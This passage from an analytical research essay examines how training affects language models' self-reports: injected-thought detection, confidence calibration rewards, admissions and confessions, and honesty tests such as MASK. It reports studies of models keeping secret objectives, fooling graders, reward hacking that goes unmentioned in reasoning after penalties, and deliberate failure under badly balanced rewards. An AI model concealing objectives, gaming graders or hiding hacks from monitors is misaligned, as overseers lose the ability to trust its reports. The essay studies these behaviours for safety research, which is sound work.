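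Most of the gain came from false alarms disappearing. The official DPO version both detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of injection trials, up from 1.7% after SFT. DPO's effect also depended on β, the weight that holds the model near its starting point. When the researchers raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, OLMo's score fell to −0.3. Their own DPO runs on Gemma's base version reached +4.6 at best, far below the +38.2 of Google's tuned version, whose training they could not reproduce.

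### Detection or disturbance

A more mundane mechanism could produce the change from a negative score to a positive one. DPO might have changed only the model's usual answer, which an injection sometimes disrupts. If the model readily says yes, disruption can remove many of those answers, especially since the judge counted incoherent replies as no. Disruption would mostly add yes answers if the model nearly always says no.

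This worry has some support. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* discusses the work of Victor Godet, who injected concepts into Mistral-22B and asked it control questions, such as whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. The injections pushed the model towards answering yes to these questions about as much as to the question about injected thoughts. But Godet later found that the model could do better than chance on a version of the task that didn't call for a yes or no answer.

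*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes how Gemma detects injected concepts. Features the researchers call gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Injecting a concept activates some of a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Features that promote "Yes" had no such effect, so injection doesn't simply push the model towards agreement.

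The mechanism resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where familiar names suppress a default "can't answer" response. In the base version of Gemma, the gates responded much more weakly to injection, which suggests that post-training built much of the mechanism. But many of the gates are active around negative answers in general, so a large enough disturbance might reduce their activity whatever the question. Godet's control questions are the right kind of test for that.

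Even on the duller account, the tuned model's yes depends causally on the injection and is much more informative than the base model's. But the account weakens the claim that the report varies with the particular state it names. The evidence from Gemma's replies seems mixed. Of 500 concepts, it detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. When it reported a thought, it named the right concept roughly half to two-thirds of the time. With "mirrors" injected, it denied noticing anything and then wrote about the limits of self-perception, so the injection apparently affected what it wrote next but not its report.

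The absence of false alarms also depended on the set-up. Gemma raised none in trials numbered 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples. When the prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injection, the model detected injections less often and raised more false alarms.

### Denials that training taught

Post-training also suppressed true detections. Chatbots often learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and in many models a single direction in the internal activity controls refusals. The researchers removed that direction from Gemma and repeated the test with a weaker injection. Detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. About 90% of the model's yes answers were still correct, and its no answers became far more informative because it missed about a third of the injections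 instead of nine-tenths.

Removing the same kind of direction also helped in four other models, though for OLMo the gain was negligible at that strength. Removing a random direction generally did not help. Lindsey saw a similar pattern in Claude. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better. Further DPO on answers that affirmed internal states, which targets the self-report itself, also raised detection in most of the models tested.

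Learned denial fits premise 3 closely, because developers reward it as the right thing for an assistant to say, and it is no less likely when there is something to report. Post-training made Gemma's "yes" depend on what was happening inside the model, but it also made "no" to the same question partly a trained reply, given regardless of the model's internal state.

### Whether a by-product can have a function

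The preference pairs that improved OLMo's reports were unrelated to injected thoughts. When the researchers split the pairs by subject and repeated the training on each subject alone, every subject produced a positive score, from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual text, with mathematics and code in between. Leaving out any one subject still gave at least +8.3. The researchers injected no thoughts during this training, so it never rewarded the model for correctly reporting one.

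On Millikan's definition, the report therefore did not gain the function of marking injections, because the fact that earlier reports marked them is not why it exists. It is closer to the thump of a heart, from which a doctor can learn a good deal about how the heart is working, though providing that information is not the thump's function. A report can likewise have access to a state and carry reliable information about it without having the function of representing it.

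The mechanism behind the report might still have a function that covers the new case, just as a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has a function that covers a branch of an unfamiliar colour. Perhaps preference pairs favour answers that make a claim only when something in the model supports it. The gates' function would then be to hold back unsupported claims, and "Yes, I detect a thought" would inherit the function of being made only when something in the model supports it. Such a mechanism could be useful in mathematics, translation and code, which would explain why training on every subject worked.

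Alternatively, the preferred answers may just have been less agreeable, and training may have raised the threshold for answering "yes" without favouring any link to evidence. That link would then be a side effect. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to show that ordinary training rewarded the gates because they shut off when a claim was justified. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* leaves open why post-training produces the gates.

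A by-product can acquire a function later. If a developer tested several versions of a model and released the one whose reports of injection were most accurate, accuracy would help explain why those reports persisted. Until something like that happens, the DPO result is evidence of a change in information, not in functional content. Anyone who thinks convention fixes meaning can say more simply that the sentence meant the same thing throughout and that the tuned model was in a better position to assert it.

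### Ratings and the question that prompts them

Researchers often ask models to rate their states on a scale. *Don't Ask* tests whether these ratings track a state the model was already in. The researchers held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight tuned models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. At every turn, on a side branch of the conversation, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9.

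To compare with the ratings, the researchers built a probe for each state. Each probe is a direction in the model's activity that separates, for example, happy from sad replies. They read the probe over the model's last reply before the question and again at the start of its answer. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive association, the first reading explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings and the second explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the average probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose.

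Asking the model about its state changed that state. The question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from where an ordinary next message would have left it, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. So the rating reflects a state that exists largely because the model was asked a question. Stated confidence seems to work differently, since Gemma had already formed its evaluation by the line break, before any question.

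The ratings meet the causal half of the definition of access, because pushing a model's activity along the direction for a state changed its rating of that state in the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations. They mostly fail the other half, because a rating tracked the probe for its own state better than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 cases, and picking one of the four at random would give 8. The strength of the associations favoured the matching probe somewhat more than chance would, but a happiness rating could still depend more on interest than on happiness, as it did by a wide margin in Llama 3.1 8B. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user.

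The probes may be partly at fault. They were good at shifting and recognising the tone of replies, which might not be the same as an internal state. A probe applied after the question may also pick up the rating the model is about to give, which would inflate the 13.6%. But neither problem is a reason to think the ratings measure the state before the question. Larger models' ratings did not track that earlier state any better or single out the model's own state any more. All eight models had been post-trained, so the results cannot show whether post-training made the ratings better or worse.

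### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can also report on its future conduct, as when a chatbot says it would not give in to pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways and asked the models to predict those rates. One of its nine tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected. A model with accurate self-knowledge should have been able to predict the subjects in which it gave in most often.

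When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, in any subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

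Other models' statements about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. That figure is inflated because it uses the average of several models' answers, which removes noise. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The models seem to have described how AI assistants behave in general, and almost nothing particular to themselves. Yet they did differ from one another, and on some tests most of the reliable variation was specific to the model.

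Predicted rates of harmful behaviour did fall by 15 percentage points when the question was about the model itself rather than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar remark that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Preference tuning could easily reward a flattering self-description over an accurate one, because raters have no way to check which is accurate. The study did not compare training stages, so this explanation of the bias is a conjecture.

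Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with narrower questions in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a model's next reply and which choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021).

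The two studies elicit different kinds of self-report. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a fact about one reply is present in the computation that produces it, so a model could draw on it directly. A tendency across hundreds of situations is not present in any single computation. If so, a model that says "I'm about to refuse" might be drawing on the computation behind that reply, while one that says "I never give in to pressure" can draw only on what it has learned about assistants.

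Even the favourable result may not involve a report on an existing state. When GPT-5.2 predicted its eventual choice in a dilemma, the prediction was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues examined a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text. They take this as a sign of more careful analysis. If they are right, the model may have predicted its choice by analysing the dilemma more carefully rather than by drawing on any information about itself.

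### How accurate reports can emerge

Accurate reports can arise without any training on reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training showed only which option each character would pick. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

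After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well but reported its weights poorly. The weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights, while the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. By step 3,000, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for reports to 0.83.

The result of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore depend on when the training stopped. Someone who tested this model at step 1,000 would have concluded that it had learned new preferences it couldn't describe. Reports also don't always catch up with choices. In the same family, 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

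The researchers found that the later version held information about the preferences five or six layers earlier, which might explain the jump. That may be early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. When they trained only the earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, so that it had to store the preferences there, its reports became markedly more accurate.

For each of 32 new characters, they then trained two small add-ons, one for the early version of the model and one for the late version. Choosing and reporting relied on more of the same weights in the add-ons with accurate reports, where the similarity between the two averaged 0.34, than in those with inaccurate reports, where it averaged 0.08. This is evidence of access that doesn't require anyone to check whether a report is true, or even to understand it.

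This training rewarded correct choices rather than preferred answers, and five numerical weights are much simpler than what a chatbot usually says about itself. The measure also separates groups better than individuals. Some add-ons with accurate reports had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but do not come from the process that made the choices. It would pass any test that only compared its reports with the facts.

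## Rewarding the report itself

OLMo's reports of injected thoughts became more accurate only as a by-product of training on other things. A developer who wants a self-report to have a particular function can try rewarding the report directly. This is easiest for stated confidence, because a suitable reward already exists. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe.

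### A score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined Brier's score with the usual reward for right answers. The model answers a question, states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and receives

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

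p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At a 60% chance, for example, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

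Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p has to be the share of right answers among cases that the model cannot tell apart. A model that is right 60% of the time and cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones gets the highest average reward by always stating 60%. If it can sort its answers into two halves, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%, and states those percentages, its average reward rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The reward therefore favours discrimination as well as calibration, but only as far as the model can detect which answers are more likely to be right.

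The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied rewards under which a model can score higher by failing on purpose. The table shows average rewards for a model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right.

| What the model does | Correctness minus Brier score | Brier score alone | Correctness minus twice the Brier score |
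|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and states 40% | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Gives its best answer and states 100% | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Damani and colleagues' version makes an honest attempt the best choice. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. Doubling the weight of the Brier score hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but made it collapse on another. On the hardest questions in a reading task, accuracy was 10%, compared with 21% after training on correctness alone. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The reward had encouraged that reply even when the model had a fair chance of answering correctly, but a user would take it as a report of ignorance.

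### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table compares the trained model's stated confidence with that of the base model and of a version rewarded only for right answers. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

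| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved with little loss of accuracy, so the training did more than shift the model's confidence figures up or down. The model also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a figure, but this explains only a small part of the gain. Without the analysis, its calibration error was still only 0.09. Asking the version trained on right answers to write such an analysis reduced that version's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

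This is the clearest case so far of training that gives a self-report the function its users want. Stated figures spread because they matched the chance of being right, and users benefit from relying on them when they match it. By Millikan's definition, the function of "80%" is therefore to mark answers that are right about 80% of the time. The same rule also encourages sincerity, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 5% but publishes 20% expects to score 0.0225 points worse than if they had published 5%.

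The information in the reports may have been in the model already. In the version rewarded only for right answers, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities of the answers' tokens separated them with an AUROC of 0.72. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of hidden signal in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues', and training with it cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, the model's last layers favoured high confidence figures for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, they mostly favoured low figures for wrong answers, though the model's internal representations changed little overall. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training sharpened a confidence signal that the pretrained model already had.

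A reward can only strengthen reports that the model sometimes makes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before this kind of training. When they trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise during training. The model had mostly switched between a few confidence values that it used often. On mathematics benchmarks, however, the trained model had a higher AUROC than the untrained one (0.82 compared with 0.72), so the reward was of some use for discrimination.

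To address this, they added a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If the model got a question right 80% of the time, a right answer had a target of 0.9 and a wrong one a target of 0.4. They also balanced the examples so that they covered the whole range of confidence levels. With this extra round, calibration error after reinforcement learning fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. The SFT also helped when the model reported its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high".

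An average error of 18 points outside mathematics is still large. On unfamiliar questions, a report may fail to perform the function that training gave it, just as a chameleon may fail to match a surface unlike any its ancestors sat on.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that such training calibrates only "a reporting interface". A Llama model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward stated different confidence for responses that gave the same answer in different words. Better working in some responses could justify this, but the stated confidence also failed to track how often the model gave that answer. They propose rewarding right answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, then measuring confidence by how much the samples agree. In Llama, this raised average AUROC from 0.70 to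 0.83. But their method does not use the self-report, so it cannot help a user who sees one answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

All of these rewards require an answer key. None exists for reports such as "I find this question interesting", and making one for reports of conduct requires someone to know what the model did.

### Admissions and beliefs

Researchers can avoid the problem with conduct by causing the misconduct themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about high-school subjects. In half of them, the assistant gave a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly, for example with "No, my previous response was false". The model was trained on the false answers as well as the admissions.

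Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even when other flights were far cheaper. When asked directly afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained version nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. Depending on the task, further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained version and none from the original.

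In these admissions, the model reported what it had been told to do, which it could still read in its instructions, not whether it had done it. It completed the hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, but admitted having them either way.

Because the questions were easy, it is unclear what the admissions tracked. When an answer to a high-school question is false, the model usually believes it is false too. "No, my previous response was false" could therefore have become linked either to the answer being false or to the model believing it was false, which is the same kind of ambiguity as in the frog's signal.

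Li and colleagues separated the two with very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer. They took that answer to be what the model believed. Suppose a model consistently dates a treaty to 1848 when the right year is 1849. The researchers could train it on either of these patterns.

| The assistant's answer | Admission that matches the truth | Admission that matches the belief |
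|---|---|---|
| "1848" | "No, my response was false" | "Yes, my response was true" |
| "1849" | "Yes, my response was true" | "No, my response was false" |

The model's honesty about hidden objectives mostly disappeared when the admissions matched only the truth, but much of it returned when they matched only the model's belief. This makes sense because the model cannot tell that 1849 is right, so training it to give the accurate admission in effect trains it to contradict what it believes.

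So a trained admission seems to mean something closer to "I said something I believe is false" than to "What I said is false". Such admissions suit an investigator looking for concealment, since a model can only conceal what it represents, but they cannot reveal mistakes that the model doesn't recognise. A developer who correctly labels a model's self-reports on questions beyond its knowledge, and trains on those labels, may make the reports more truthful on those questions while weakening the link between what the model says and what it believes.

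The experiment is better evidence about what the admissions depend on than about their function. The training was SFT, so it did not select honest admissions over dishonest ones. Li and colleagues also inferred the model's belief from its repeated answers. A side effect of the training could explain some of the confessions. When a user's instruction conflicted with the developer's, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. A model that is less obedient in general is also more likely to ignore an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but was not the main cause.

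### Confessions

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method that rewards admissions during reinforcement learning. After the model answers, it is asked to report whether it followed its instructions. Another language model scores the report for accuracy, and this score is separate from the reward for the answer. A model that cheats successfully therefore keeps its reward for the answer and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

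In one experiment, a model had to write lines with a set number of words, and it learned to fool a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong count. As it got better at this, it also came to confess the fault in nearly all the affected answers. The experiment had no comparison run without confession training, so it doesn't show how much of this honesty came from the confession reward.

There is a stronger case that a confession has a useful function than that an ordinary self-report does, because the confession is rewarded separately from the answer. A preference comparison scores the answer and the self-report together, so admitting a failure can lower the total. With separate rewards, training reinforces an admission because it matches what the model did, or at least the judge's assessment of what it did. The judge can still miss a well-hidden cheat, and confessing to it might then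 lower the confession's reward.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose group has tried similar training, doubts that the confessions improved because the model became more honest. He thinks such training improves honesty only when the model would otherwise have lied. He points to another test by Li and colleagues, in which most of the benefit disappeared when they trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as context. The original model already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so there was almost no dishonesty to correct.

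OpenAI's model, GPT-5 Thinking, also confessed fairly well before any confession training, and the researchers found no case of it deliberately leaving something out. Marks therefore suspects that the training made the confessions more thorough. OpenAI's researchers accept that this may be right, but they don't rule out a gain in honesty. More thorough confessions are still useful to the reader, but the improvement is in accuracy, and it is little evidence of whether the model would confess something it had reason to hide.

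Marks is also cautious about whether a separate confession could escape the pressures that distort ordinary answers. His group trained a model to be honest in a specially marked part of its output. When they also trained the assistant to lie about some fact, the marked part contained the same lie. Training the assistant itself on honest self-reports worked better, raising average honesty from 27% to 52% in five unfamiliar settings. Marks still thinks that a separate honest output should be possible. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tries a stricter separation by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights. These are switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter cannot change that work.

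### Admissions that nothing rewards

A model that has learned to admit failure may lose the habit with further training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to say when it had failed to solve a number puzzle. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only solved puzzles, and repeated this stage 20 times with different random seeds.

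The 20 versions performed similarly at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The average admission rate was 63%, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning, and ten versions ended above the starting rate and ten below it. The rate also ranged from 19% to 85% when the researchers made an even smaller change, altering only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding.

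This looks more like drift than selection against admissions, and a comparison with a meaningless phrase supports that reading. When the researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, the phrase's frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

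Training also worked somewhat against admissions, because they occur only in failed attempts and training makes the wording of failed attempts less likely. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding admissions from this effect raised their rate by 19 points on average, but later experiments did not show that shielding reliably made the runs more alike.

How often a version admits failure greatly affects how far a user can trust an answer without an admission. Suppose that two versions each solve 40% of the puzzles and never report a failure when they have succeeded. If one admits 90% of its failures and the other admits 26%, their answers without an admission are right 87% and 47% of the time, respectively. Both versions learned the admission from the same examples, so on a historical theory it presumably has the same content in both. But its absence is good evidence of success only in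 the first version, and a user can't tell from a single answer which version produced it.

Feng and colleagues reduced the drift by penalising departures from the starting model in failed attempts. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 to 9 points, but puzzle-solving got somewhat worse. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 28 to 9 points and puzzle-solving improved slightly. As in RLHF, such a penalty helps only if the starting model's reports were good. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread, so the instability is not universal.

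### Penalising the mention

Training can also discourage a model from reporting a behavior without stopping the behavior itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which pressure against reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

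According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

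After the change, reasoning that mentions no hack is weaker evidence that the model didn't hack. Suppose the model hacked 20 of every 100 tasks at the start, the number of hacks then rose by 26%, and its reasoning never mentioned a hack it hadn't carried out. Among tasks where the reasoning mentioned no hack, the share that were hacked would have risen from about 3% to about 11%, even though the reasoning would have mentioned hacks less often overall.

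The words in the reasoning may have kept their meaning. When the model wrote that it was taking a shortcut, it may still have been right. But the incentive to leave such admissions out changed when the model made them. OpenAI's confessions avoid this incentive because an accurate admission earns the same reward however bad the conduct is. If a developer rewards the report and the conduct together, a model can improve its score by changing either one, and the report is often easier to change.

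### Statements about a model's own nature

Some self-reports can't be checked against a known answer, and developers decide what the model should say. When asked whether it was conscious, Claude Opus 4.5 said it noticed something like curiosity but did not know whether any experience lay behind it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they did not think they were conscious. The essay *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* collects these replies and discusses where Claude's uncertainty comes from.

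The essay distinguishes two possible origins of Claude's expressed uncertainty. Anthropic may have given Claude the arguments for uncertainty and left it free to disagree, in which case the uncertainty could be a view Claude holds. Or training may have rewarded expressions of uncertainty and penalised confident claims, in which case Claude would express uncertainty regardless of what else was going on inside the model. The essay calls this second kind of uncertainty performative and compares it to the way censored Chinese models have learned to deny things they represent as true.

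Anthropic's statements support both accounts. In its constitution for Claude, the company invites the model to question and challenge the document. But Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare there, said in an interview that the aim was for Claude to answer with uncertainty "that reflects our genuine uncertainty". Fish added that the company would also want any independent perspective of Claude's to show, but that training overwhelmingly shapes such answers. Anthropic also wrote in 2024 that it had previously trained models to say they were not sentient.

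Anthropic gives reasons for the policy. Its constitution says the company wants neither to overstate the chance that Claude has moral status nor to dismiss it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview adds that the model probably lacks reliable access to its own states and that it is appropriate for the model to say this. In the same document, Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It traced the hedges largely to training data about Claude's character, judged the model's interest in the subject excessive and sometimes "overly performative", and said it would like to avoid directly training such assertions.

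A performative statement can still be true. Nobody knows whether Claude is conscious, so "I don't know whether I'm conscious" may be as accurate as any answer available. The statement also isn't insincere just because it came from training. It would be insincere only if something in the model represented a different answer, as GPT-4.1 represented the secret objective it was denying. The analogy with censored models assumes that Claude has such a hidden belief, but the essay offers no direct evidence of one.

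The statement is also very weak evidence about consciousness. If Claude would give the same answer whether or not it had experiences, the answer carries zero bits of information about them on Skyrms's measure. The same is true of the denials from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro if their developers trained the models to give them. In that case, the differences between the three models are better evidence about the companies' policies than about whether the models are conscious.

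Butlin and Viebahn's idea of proxy assertion fits this case better than it fits "I'm confident", because Anthropic has a view about Claude's nature and Claude is reporting it. Listeners can reasonably take the answer as Anthropic's position, expressed in the first person, and ask the company to defend it.

If Claude had weighed the arguments and could have rejected them, its agreement would be some evidence that the arguments are good, as any capable reader's would be. But that agreement would be a philosophical opinion, which a reader with no special access to Claude could also reach.

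Adding hedges does not solve the problem. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude Mythos 5, 99% of the model's responses included a statement that it could not distinguish accurate self-perception from an imitation of it, and 82% included a statement that its opinion of its situation might be a product of training. The second point is probably true, but the model could have learned it from text about AI. Anthropic suggests that recent models may mention it more often because their training data contains more discussion of these risks.

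Such a report is informative only if the model could give a different answer when the facts are different. A developer could train a model only on self-reports that someone can check, such as reports of injected thoughts, and leave out questions about consciousness. The model's answer to those questions would still reflect what people have written about AI, but the developer would not have chosen it in advance.

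## What honesty tests measure if meanings have shifted

An honesty test compares what a model says with what it believes, and researchers usually have to infer both from the model's words. If training has changed what those words mean, a model can pass the test while misleading its users, or fail it without lying.

### Truthfulness, honesty, sincerity and calibration

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions of truthfulness and honesty. They describe the world as a set of variables that influence one another, and an agent's beliefs as its own probabilities for those variables. Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable Y and the agent answers "y". The answer is truthful if

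Y = y

and honest if y is the agent's best guess:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′

where P stands for the agent's own probabilities.

For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues also imagine a referee who wrongly suspects excellent linesmen of taking bribes and overrules them. That call is honest too, because it matches the referee's mistaken belief. A corrupt referee who thinks a player is offside but says otherwise to help a team is dishonest, but may be right.

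Sincerity concerns what a speaker is trying to convey. Suppose a job applicant was fired and then enrolled at a university. When asked what happened with the last job, the applicant says, "After that, I went back to university." This is truthful, and honest by the definition above, but insincere if the applicant is trying to hide the firing. The person who said "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue was sincere, though the words didn't match what the person believed.

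Calibration is distinct from both truthfulness and honesty. A quiz player who always states 30% confidence and gets 30% of answers right is perfectly calibrated but usually untruthful. A player who sincerely reports 90% confidence and gets 60% right is honest but badly calibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated but dishonest. Suppose the forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 50% on the rest, but publishes 70% every day. It rains on 70% of days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but none of them states what the forecaster believes.

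A model can also have calibrated confidence scores that its users never see. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that has 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. If it words every answer as "The answer is X", its users get no warning about the 15 wrong ones.

Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't cover this case, because it leaves out how sure the agent is. If an agent puts the chance of sun at 40%, rain at 35% and fog at 25%, "It's sunny" is the honest answer, even though the agent thinks it is probably false. Adding "I'm confident" would make the answer misleading, but the definition doesn't classify that addition as honest or dishonest unless the agent's confidence is one of the variables.

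### What training on feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore help train honesty, but this is difficult for questions whose answers the developers cannot check.

Suppose developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as the reward. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer is right about every training example, both policies earn the same reward. They differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, and they prove two results about it:

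- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

The assumptions are strong, because a robustly capable agent chooses the best policy for its training objective under every change in its environment, which no current model does. The result about a perfect evaluator shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to a training method that favours honest agents for some other reason, for example by using evidence from inside the model.

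Friedl and colleagues also assume that developers and agent share a language in which each question refers unambiguously to one variable. This assumption fails if preference fine-tuning has changed what "I'm confident" means. A model that says "I'm confident" whenever a rater would approve is an evaluation simulator, and it is often dishonest if the phrase has its ordinary English meaning. But if the phrase has come to mean that a rater would approve, as it may have, the model is honestly answering a different question from the one it was meant to be asked. The theorems can't be used to determine which description is correct, because they take the question's meaning as given.

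### The design of MASK

The best-known test that separates honesty from accuracy is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. It might have to write publicity for someone who wants the poverty rate to look low.
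2. In a neutral setting, they ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which value each reply commits to, and a program compares the values.

A model that consistently gives 11.4% in the neutral setting but 4% under pressure has lied, while one that gives 4% both times is inaccurate but honest. The published score is the share of examples without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the model's neutral answers are inconsistent and the researchers conclude that it has no belief. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers do not check for an intention to mislead, which most definitions of lying require, but they chose scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly deceive somebody.

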